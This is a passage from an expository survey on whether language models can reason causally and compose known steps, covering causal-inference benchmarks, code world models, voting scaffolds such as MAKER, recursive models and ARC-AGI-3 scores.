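DoWhy, an open-source software library, can do the check in step 3. For any graph, a procedure called the ID algorithm either finds a formula or shows that none exists. If the model included stone size in the graph but the hospital had never recorded it, the program would report that the question cannot be answered from the data.

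### The same models with and without tools

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested how well models can check for themselves whether a causal effect can be computed. They gave twelve models invented stories with matching data and let them write code. In one story, a hidden soil property influences both whether farmers irrigate and how fast their fields erode. The models recovered the graphs from the stories almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be computed when the graph did not allow it. Even models that got nearly every answerable question right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The ID algorithm does not produce this error when given the right graph, so a tool that runs it should help a great deal.

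*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) provides the clearest comparison for step 4. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same analysis plans with different amounts of help. One test used a job-training programme that a randomized experiment found had raised yearly earnings by $1,794. The researchers replaced the experiment's control group with people from two general surveys. These people differed so much from the trainees that a simple comparison makes the programme seem to cut earnings by $8,498 with one survey and $15,205 with the other. The researchers also disguised the data in case the model remembered the published answer.

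When the model wrote and ran its own code, its error was not reliably smaller than the effect, even when the instructions named a suitable method. With Netflix's fixed sequence of calculations and checks, the median error was 19 per cent for the easier survey and 52 per cent for the harder one. The workflow certified the harder result in only one of its runs. But Netflix was testing its own product. In its workflow, a person also chooses the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for, so the test shows what tools add once somebody has done steps 1 and 2.

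Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, left more of the design to the models. Nine models chose research designs for questions from real papers, then applied them to matching artificial data. They recovered both the right effect and its standard error in 15.0 per cent of cases with their own designs, and in 51.5 per cent when they received the reference design and its technical conventions. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from code that did not run. When the code ran with both designs, the models got the right answer with the reference design 98.5 per cent of the time. Claude agents had helped to build the reference designs, and the two Claude models did best with them. Without those two models, the success rate still rose from 9.3 to 39.4 per cent.

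Code can also hinder causal reasoning. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find causes and choose treatments in hidden artificial systems, with only four turns to gather evidence and answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without code, with code, and with a scaffold that separates planning, analysis and interpretation.

| Model | No code | Code | Separate stages |
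|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 79 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 77 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 61 | 69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53 | 19 | 51 |

Chen and colleagues explain that writing code used up turns that some models needed to gather evidence. The losses might shrink with more turns, so these figures may reflect the turn limit as much as the tool.

Using more tokens does not reliably improve scores either. On the more realistic of Leban and colleagues' two exams, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and used about 5,000 tokens per task. Another model used about 456,000 per task and came seventh.

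### When the graph is wrong

The program in step 3 takes the graph as given. If the model leaves out stone size, or draws the arrow from treatment to size instead of from size to treatment, the program does not call for comparing patients with similar stones, and the routine uses the overall figures.

| Graph | Adjusts for size? | Advantage of A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size affects treatment | Yes | 5.4 points | −1.2 to 11.9 |
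| No stone size | No | −4.6 points | −10.5 to 1.3 |
| Treatment affects size | No | −4.6 points | −10.5 to 1.3 |

The wrong graphs produce the narrower interval. A confidence interval measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, not doubt about the graph. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the wrong interval would run from −6.4 to −2.7, and the agent would confidently recommend the worse treatment.

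Models do make such mistakes. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions from published studies and textbooks. The model named the right general type of research design in 81 per cent of cases but got every detail right in only 38 per cent. In 42 cases it left out variables it should have adjusted for, as when the agent omits stone size. In 10 it adjusted for something it should not have, such as an effect of the treatment.

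The errors are less varied than these counts suggest. In 24 cases, all about one study of home visits to young children, the model apparently took the word "assignment" to mean random assignment and adjusted for nothing, so more than half of the omissions may come from a single misreading. The 38 per cent also reflects harsh scoring, because in 28 cases the model gave the quantity the wrong technical name, which need not change the estimate.

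Data can expose some of these mistakes. Netflix's workflow checks whether the treatment groups were alike before treatment, using a standardized difference that should stay below 0.2. For stone size, the difference would be about 1.2, far above that limit. But the check covers only variables that somebody has listed as coming before the treatment, so it would not help a model that had listed stone size as an effect.

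As with the two hospitals that had identical tables, we can't tell from the numbers whether the operation affected the size of the stones or the size affected the choice of operation, but we can tell from the dates of the scans. If a doctor measured the stones before the operation, the operation did not affect that measurement.

If nobody recorded stone size, a program can still calculate the E-value, which is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the whole association. The E-value for B's apparent advantage is about 1.3, so a fairly weak factor would be enough. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated E-values accurately in several smoking examples without being given the formula. The calculation can show that a conclusion is fragile,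 but it doesn't identify the missing factor, so somebody still has to think of stone size.

A language model's general knowledge can help an algorithm find causal graphs. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) used a model's guesses about which variables affect which as the algorithm's starting point. Accuracy, measured as the chance of ranking a real link above a false one, rose by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. Earlier models were less useful. Huntington-Klein and Murray's *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024) found them only slightly more likely to pick the factors that experts had chosen for a heart-drug study than other factors, and their answers changed with the order of the options. The position paper *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues for the claim in its title.

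An experiment avoids the need for a graph. If the hospital assigned treatments by coin toss, it could compare the results directly, but it would need about 850 patients per treatment for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5.4 points.

### Simulators written as code

A model can also write its causal knowledge as a program, called a code world model, that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Suppose a home robot has to keep a fern's soil moist, and a sensor measures moisture from 0 to 100.

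1. The model writes a first version, in which moisture falls by 4 each day and rises by 30 if the robot waters the plant.
2. The scaffold runs the program on past days. For one day the program predicts 52, but the sensor read 45.
3. The scaffold shows the model this error. The model sees that the day was hot and changes the program so that moisture falls by 11 on hot days.
4. The scaffold tests the new version on all the records, and the model keeps revising it until the predictions fit or the budget runs out.
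5. A search program tries different watering schedules in the simulator and picks a good one. If a later prediction fails, the scaffold adds that day to the records and the revision starts again.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that WorldCoder, an agent from 2024, repairs its program in roughly this way. GIF-MCTS has a model write many versions of a program and keeps those that best explain the records. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes its use in 18 environments. The repeated writing and testing can take a lot of computation.

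The alternative is to have the language model predict each step directly, but *G-Sim* (2025) warns that the model's errors then compound. If each prediction has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting 50 in a row right is 36 per cent. A program gives the same output for the same input, and, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out, people can inspect and replay it.

A simulator can still be consistently wrong. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts a simulator only if it runs without breaking the declared rules of its world, and sometimes has a second model criticize it. These checks catch errors in translating the rules into code, but a program that faithfully implements a false rule will pass.

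Checking a simulator against records can also miss a wrong cause. Suppose the fern's owner opens the window on hot days, and the draught, not the heat, dries the soil. A simulator in which heat dries the soil fits every record as well as one in which the draught does. The difference matters when the robot considers keeping the window shut, because the heat-based simulator will wrongly predict that this has no effect on the soil.

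### Agents that choose experiments

The robot could find out whether the draught or the heat was the cause by shutting the window on a hot day. If moisture then falls by 4, the cause was the draught, and if it falls by 11, it was the heat. An agent that works this way lists the explanations that fit its evidence, finds an action for which they predict different results, carries it out and drops the explanations whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until one explanation remains or it can run no more tests. In *CausaLab* (2026), agents similarly change a crystal's properties and then predict the frequency of another crystal that follows the same hidden laws.

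*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such agents go wrong. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome in artificial systems whose variables had random names, so memory could not help. Observations cost money, and experiments cost more. The agents needed experiments that change one variable while holding the others fixed, because otherwise a variable that affects the outcome only through another one looks like a direct cause.

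Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it received results from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the other variables were free to change. It rarely ran controlled experiments itself. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5 per cent of the errors across 3,779 runs with various models to poor experiments and the rest to misreading the evidence. Their method somewhat inflates the share attributed to poor experiments, because they assign each error to the earliest step that failed, and an agent that never gathers good evidence can't show whether it would have misread it.

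They then multiplied the budget by 125, which raised success from 17 to 78 per cent, though the agent still ran hardly any controlled experiments. Four basic statistical tools raised success above 78 per cent on the original budget. The agent used them to analyse observations, which used little of the budget, and this worked because these systems had no hidden causes. The same tools might not help a hospital that had not recorded stone size, which would then be a hidden cause. A more advanced toolbox for checking causal graphs made no difference, because the agent had not reached a conclusion to check.

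A written five-step procedure was better at changing the models' behaviour. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to do so, and their success rates reached 87, 73 and 40 per cent. Three others ran controlled experiments without the procedure. Of these, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time, but the other two reached only 60 and 53 per cent. Written instructions can therefore supply some of the skill of experimenting.

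Every model struggles with harder problems. In another part of *ACED*, an agent has 15 experiments to repair a failing production system with about 25 controls. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for a short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) found that a classical algorithm outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though they present their results as a calibration of the test and not a judgement of the models.

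Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control by itself in 94 per cent of cases but tried a working repair in only half. Its failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of systems with two independent causes. Agents normally had access only to their own notes and the latest result. Giving GPT-6 Astra its full history raised the share of cases it both repaired and explained correctly from 41 to 56 per cent.

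### What is left to the model

In the kidney stone pipeline, software can do every step after the causal graph is drawn. Drawing the graph requires knowing that surgeons consider stone size before choosing an operation, and the recommendation depends on this causal knowledge. The pipeline therefore supplies causal calculation, at which GPT-4 was weak on CLadder, but leaves much of the causal judgement to the model or a person.

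A model may have memorized the right graph, since kidney stones are a standard example in statistics teaching. Zečević and colleagues would call this parroting, but it would be good enough for this question. At a hospital with unusual habits, the model would have to detect that it lacks information about how the surgeons choose treatments, then read their guidelines, query them or propose a trial. Detecting that gap also takes causal reasoning, and none of the programs in the pipeline does it.

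Defenders of scaffolds can answer that human scientists depend on the same tools. An epidemiologist uses software to adjust for stone size, and nobody concludes that she can't reason about causes. She too may leave out an important variable, and Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which many teams analysed the same data and got varying results. This comparison is a good reply to the claim that reasoning with tools doesn't count. A scaffold also meets the demand for an explicit causal model, because its graph is stored in a file where a doctor can see and correct a wrong arrow.

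The reply does not show that models choose graphs as well as experts do, because none of these evaluations gave the same tasks to human analysts working under the same limits. Models' mistakes may also be harder to catch. When research teams disagree, readers can see that something is uncertain, but in one of Zhang and colleagues' early tests, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 where the reference was 1.428. One case does not show how common this is, but it is a reason not to rely on a second model to check the first one's graph.

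## Combining known steps into new solutions

Chen and colleagues allowed models only a few experiments to repair a production system. The models rarely succeeded when the system had two independent causes of failure, because they had to find two remedies and apply them together. One of the oldest objections to neural networks is that they can't combine known parts in this way.

### The systematicity argument

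In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized neural networks as a theory of the mind in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*. They began from what they called systematicity, the fact that people who have one mental ability also have closely related ones. For example, any English speaker who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog".

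Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The mind has symbols for the dog, the cat and chasing, and a rule for arranging them that determines who chased whom. A mind that can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. A neural network, however, could be trained to respond correctly to one sentence and not the other, so any systematicity it showed would be an accident of its training. Somebody might design a network whose activity does have parts and rules for combining them, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would only be a way of building the symbolic mind they were defending.

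They asked why people behave systematically, and thought that a theory which also allows unsystematic minds does not explain this. They did not prove that a network can't behave systematically, but later researchers turned the argument into a prediction. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) summarizes it as the view that compositional generalization, meaning success on new combinations of familiar parts, is unlikely in networks.

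Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with SCAN, a task described in *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024). A network reads a command such as "walk left" and must produce the matching actions, in this case turning left and then walking. It could memorize whole commands, but it can only handle combinations missing from the training data if it learns what each word contributes. Networks of the time that had seen "jump" only by itself almost always failed on "jump twice", even though they had practised "walk twice" and many similar commands.

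In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a long series of tiny invented languages. In each one, the network saw a few phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases made of the same words. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to learn how to combine words. It had no built-in symbols or grammar, but in unfamiliar languages it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. It still failed when the answers had to be longer than those it had practised.

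Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that this network became systematic because of its training, not its architecture, which leaves open why people are always systematic. That is a fair point about psychology, but the network still shows that a machine can learn to combine known parts.

### Separate parts and combined skills

"Modular" can describe how a system is built or what it can do, and a system can be modular in one sense but not the other. A robot with separate modules for recognising objects and moving its arm may still be unable to pick up an unfamiliar combination of cup and saucer, while a network without planned divisions may be able to.

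A network can also develop divisions that nobody planned. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) asks whether networks need explicit symbolic mechanisms to solve problems by combining simpler functions, or learn to do so in training. Other researchers cite it as evidence that undivided networks can form modular subnetworks. Nayebi's theorem does not settle the question, because it requires an agent's memory to preserve certain distinctions but not to store them separately.

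The claim that general intelligence needs composition is most convincing as a claim about behaviour. A cook who knows 50 techniques and uses four in each dish has 230,300 possible combinations. She can't practise them all, so she has to be able to cook dishes she has never made, but this doesn't imply that her brain has a separate part for each technique.

### How errors multiply

A system may know every step of a task and still fail because the task has many steps. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

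Harrington and colleagues' web agent seems to have had this trouble. After training, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. If its chance of error had been the same at every step, it would have completed about 5 per cent of the ten-step chains.

Voting can reduce such errors. Suppose five copies of the model answer each step, and the scaffold accepts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 steps, so the chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly rises to 99 per cent.

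But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes this to their shared training data, prompt details that mislead all of them, and their influence on each other when they interact. It calls the result "confabulation consensus", in which many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

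*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a hidden state to represent shared errors. Voters err independently in both the normal state and the failure state, but at different rates, and errors are rare in the normal state. The table below applies this idea to the 1,000-step task. A "trap" is a step on which each vote has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. The other steps are slightly easier than before, so a single vote is still right 99 per cent of the time on average.

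| Chance of completing 1,000 steps | One vote | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.004% | 99% | almost 100% |
| One step in 1,000 is a trap | 0.004% | 37% | 37% |
| One step in 200 is a trap | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A few traps undo most of the benefit, and extra votes don't help because the majority is nearly always wrong on those steps. The problem would not show up in the model's average accuracy, which is 99 per cent in every row.

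Clustered errors can also be an advantage. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) examines a tax calculation with five linked parts, including classifying the sale, finding the country that may tax it and choosing the rate. If a system gets each part right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for only 59 per cent of sales. If all its errors fall on the same difficult sales, that figure rises to 90 per cent. Errors that fall on the same cases therefore help when they come from different steps, although they hurt when they come from different voters. According to the paper, passing work between agents can introduce new errors, and dividing a task among more agents does not necessarily improve the result.

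### Models that fail on long problems

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence that language models cannot combine known steps into new solutions. In *Faith and Fate*, they tested models of that period on problems such as multiplying large numbers, which require many small calculations in the right order. They argued that the models succeeded by matching pieces of calculations from their training data rather than by learning a general procedure, and that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as problems grow.

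*-CFQ* (2020) had already suggested that more training data would help but would not be enough. It tested networks on translating questions into database queries. Performance kept improving as the training set grew, but new combinations of familiar elements stayed difficult at every size.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, revived the debate. It compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's V3, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

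On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard ones, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models could solve somewhat harder puzzles before failing, but the paper concluded that they too reached a fundamental limit.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test confuses the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A model that has to list every move may run out of space, and the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. A long solution is also not necessarily difficult, because each move in that puzzle follows from a simple rule. Some of the other puzzles had no solution. The comment recommends accepting other kinds of answer, such as a program that generates the moves. Its human co-author credits the language model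 Claude Opus with most of the writing.

These are good objections to the hardest puzzles, but the models failed well before they ran out of space. One account puts the collapse after five or six disks and another at about eight, which takes only 255 moves. Compounding errors better explain the sudden drop. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would solve five disks 73 per cent of the time, eight disks 8 per cent of the time and ten disks 0.003 per cent of the time. Its scores would collapse even if it reasoned equally well about every move.

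The experiment shows that these models could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps in one attempt, but not that they failed to understand the procedure. Most people would also lose track somewhere in 1,023 moves, and it would be more sensible for them to write a short program instead.

### Composition from ordinary training

To test whether scaling up a network enables it to combine known steps in new ways, researchers need to know exactly which combinations it has already seen, and nobody knows this for text from the internet. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, therefore used artificial tasks. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed set, much as a cook combines a few techniques in each dish. In the main experiments, a module is a grid of numbers, and the sum of the chosen grids determines the right output for any input.

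A network with no special architecture received an input and a description of the task. It trained on some combinations of modules and then attempted new ones. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three. The researchers described the tasks in six ways, including a list of the modules, an instruction in words and a handful of examples. With all six, a large enough network scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the new combinations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average answer.

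Larger networks did better, even though a larger network can also memorize more. The researchers' explanation is that the general solution becomes much simpler than memorization as the number of tasks grows. Going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of possible trios from 560 to 4,960, so a network that memorized tasks would need far more capacity. But they prove that a network can handle every combination with a size that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, although in these experiments it usually did.

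The training data also had to include every module often enough, because the network did worse with modules that it saw only rarely. It had to link the modules to each other too. Suppose the cook has used her sweet techniques only with other sweet ones and her savoury techniques only with other savoury ones. She has practised all of them, but she can't tell from experience what happens when she mixes the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues prove that in their tasks, training data with this kind of gap fits more than one answer. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result for images, where the variety of combinations matters more than the number of examples.

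A simple probe could identify a task's modules from a network's activity when the network succeeded, but did worse when the network failed. Similarly, four image generators were better at drawing a requested combination of things when a probe could find each thing in their activity. In a sense, then, these networks formed the separable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needs, though nobody had built them in.

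This is strong evidence that composition does not need a special architecture, but much weaker evidence that a given language model has learned to compose. The tasks are artificial, and Redhardt and colleagues list many studies in which larger models still did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. Nobody knows whether internet text links all the modules that matter. It probably covers cooking well, but it may not cover the repair of an unusual production system with two faults.

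### A million steps without an error

People who build scaffolds accept that models make mistakes and try to stop the mistakes from accumulating. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took on the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. Most of them work at the technology company Cognizant. Their scaffold, MAKER, has a model make one move at a time:

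1. The scaffold sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model sees nothing else of the history.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requests another. Such answers are often a sign that the model has become confused.
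4. The scaffold repeats the request and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The position in the winning answer becomes the input for the next move.

The strategy is simple. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that moves a different disk.

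Let p be the chance that a single vote is right and k the lead that an answer needs. If all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chosen model, GPT-4.1 mini, made the wrong move 0.22 per cent of the time. According to the formula, a lead of two votes would give it a 0.6 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three would give it a 99 per cent chance. The required lead grows very slowly with the number of moves, and four would be enough for a billion moves.

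The actual run finished without a single error. Meyerson and colleagues had estimated in advance what various models would cost if they wanted a 95 per cent chance of success:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead required | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

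GPT-4.1 nano costs the least per token of the four commercial models, but it would have cost 12 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini because it needs so many votes. The researchers did not choose gpt-oss-20B, the cheapest option overall, because its provider's service was less reliable.

The savings depend on voting after every move. If each copy wrote out 1,000 moves before a vote, their answers would often differ somewhere, and the total cost would be about six times higher by the researchers' formula. With 10,000 moves before each vote, it would be more than two billion times higher.

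Shared errors did occur. On more steps than expected, the first two votes were both wrong, and the rule about length and format removed some of these cases. One step took 18 votes. The model received each peg as a list of disks with the top one last, but in two wrong answers among the published samples, it mistook the first disk for the top one and so moved disk 13 onto a peg where it was not allowed. The right answer still won, but if the model had been more likely to misread the list than to read it correctly, the wrong answer would have won and the whole run would have failed.

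A few lines of ordinary code can solve this puzzle at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to test whether a system of language models can stay reliable over a very long task. It evidently can when the steps are this small and uniform.

### Recursive calls and revision loops

MAKER's steps form a single sequence, but many problems divide into subproblems that divide further. A recursive language model can open an empty context for one subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this procedure. The model writes special markers to open a subproblem or return an answer, while the scaffold keeps the unfinished problems in a stack and shows the model only the top one. If the model never returns an answer to that problem, the whole computation can't produce an answer either.

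Suppose an online shop wants to know which month had the most voucher complaints, but its records are far too long for the context window. The model can write a short program that splits the records by month, then call itself on each month and compare the 12 counts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, report that this kind of scaffold handles inputs more than ten times the length of the context window. With GPT-5, the scaffold beat compaction by a median of 26 per cent over several tests and the coding agent Claude Code by 13 per cent, at a similar cost. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way improved its results by a median of 28 per cent.

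*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares recursive models with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In ordinary reasoning, the model's context contains everything it has written so far, while in the recursive version it contains only the current part, so a small problem inside a huge one can look the same as a small problem alone. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, since the system handles each part the same way wherever it occurs, but the stack that makes this possible is in the scaffold, not the network.

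In a revision loop, the model proposes a complete solution, a program tests it, and the model uses the result to improve its next attempt. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this the defining theme of that year's work on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the versions they discuss, a puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle follows a different rule. One of the loops writes its candidate rules in English. Another writes them in Python and builds a library of useful pieces of code that it can combine in later attempts, an explicit form of modular composition.

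On ARC-AGI-2, a loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. Newer models have overtaken both, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible in late 2026, but they show how much a scaffold could add to an unchanged model. How much a scaffold can add is also a question for ARC-AGI-3, where the puzzles are interactive games.

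### Who finds the steps

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, people supplied the strategy, defined each step as one move, and knew that the model needed only the position of the disks and the previous move. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The experiment doesn't show that the scaffold supplied composition in the full sense, because the task didn't include working out how to divide the problem. The researchers do note that this is the strategy language models most often suggest when they aren't given one. The model could therefore have supplied the plan itself for a puzzle this famous.

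They also tried a version in which the system splits up the problem itself. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for joining the answers, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this for each part until the problems are simple enough to solve directly or it reaches a fixed depth. It votes again as it joins the answers. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role, and enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This is impressive because *Faith and Fate* used this kind of problem as evidence against the models. But many textbooks explain the usual way to split up a multiplication, so the test doesn't show that a system can split up a problem nobody has split up before.

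Voting may fail on that kind of problem. It increases the chance of the right answer only if the model is more likely to give it than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the right plan 40 per cent of the time and one wrong plan 60 per cent of the time, voting until one plan leads by three will select the right plan only 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than taking the first answer. Two good plans may also be worded so differently that a program can't count them as votes for the same thing. The researchers suggest that a language model could judge whether answers are equivalent, but this would add another step that can go wrong.

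Revision loops are a better answer to the objection, because they don't require the steps to be known in advance. The pairs of grids in an ARC-AGI puzzle let a program reject a wrong rule, so the loop can search until it finds one that works. Chollet and colleagues say that this succeeds reliably when the model's training covers the subject well enough and there is a way to check the answer. They found signs that training had covered even their own puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the puzzles or any colours.

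Many tasks have no such check. *DIANOIA* (2026) contrasts programming problems, where tests can settle whether an answer is right, with open-ended questions, where a system can often rely only on the models' own opinions. It proposes having several reviewers look at the evidence for each answer. If three reviewers are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about 0.8 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the paper's formula gives 6.6 per cent.

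Dividing a problem into steps can also lose the information that the solution depends on. Suppose a change to the shop's vouchers in March caused a rise in complaints in October. If each call reads one month of records and returns only a count, no part of the system receives information about both the change and the complaints. A different division would reveal the connection, but somebody would already have to suspect the connection to choose that division. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

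Defenders of scaffolds can reply that people rarely find new ways to divide a problem into steps either. Children learn long multiplication from a teacher, and hardly any would have invented it. By that standard, a system that combines a model's knowledge of familiar methods with a scaffold's reliability already does much of what an educated adult does, and the steps do not have to be combined entirely inside the model's weights. The reply is weaker for research and unfamiliar repairs, where finding a useful way to divide the problem is often the discovery itself. A scaffold can help the model search for such a division and carry it out, but the model still has to propose it.

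## The same model with different scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

The older ARC-AGI puzzles give the solver a few examples of a hidden rule. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the solver has to produce its own examples by playing an unfamiliar game without instructions. It must find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win in few moves. Several groups have tested the same models on these games with different scaffolds, so their results help show what a scaffold can change without changing the model's weights.

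### The games and the scoring

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Each game has several levels, of which the first is easy and later ones combine mechanisms from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

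The game cd82 calls for all three faculties. The player has to reproduce a pattern shown in a corner of the grid, using one key that turns a bucket and another that dips it in paint. Pressing a key to learn what it does is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The player then has to remember the result or use another move to relearn it. Finally, the player has to combine turning and dipping in the right order.

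The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number made by people who had never seen the game. If a typical person who completes a level needs h moves and the AI needs a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for solutions that use very few moves. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, weighted 1 to 5, an AI that completes only the first three, each with twice the human number of moves, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 per cent. In official runs, the foundation stops an AI that uses five times the human number of moves on a level.

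ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only about 48 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can practise on the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. Its April paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. The available scores for the same model on both sets support the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 per cent on the public games and 1.5 per cent on the semi-private ones (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

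### The scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra with two scaffolds, Standard and Provider Adapter.

Other groups have used the public games. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. NVIDIA reports a perfect score for its coding agent AVO with Claude Opus 5, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score for an open-source toolkit with the same model. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's report, gives results for two models with one scaffold.

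| Model | Scaffold | Games | Run by | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | ARC Prize | 13.3% | not given |
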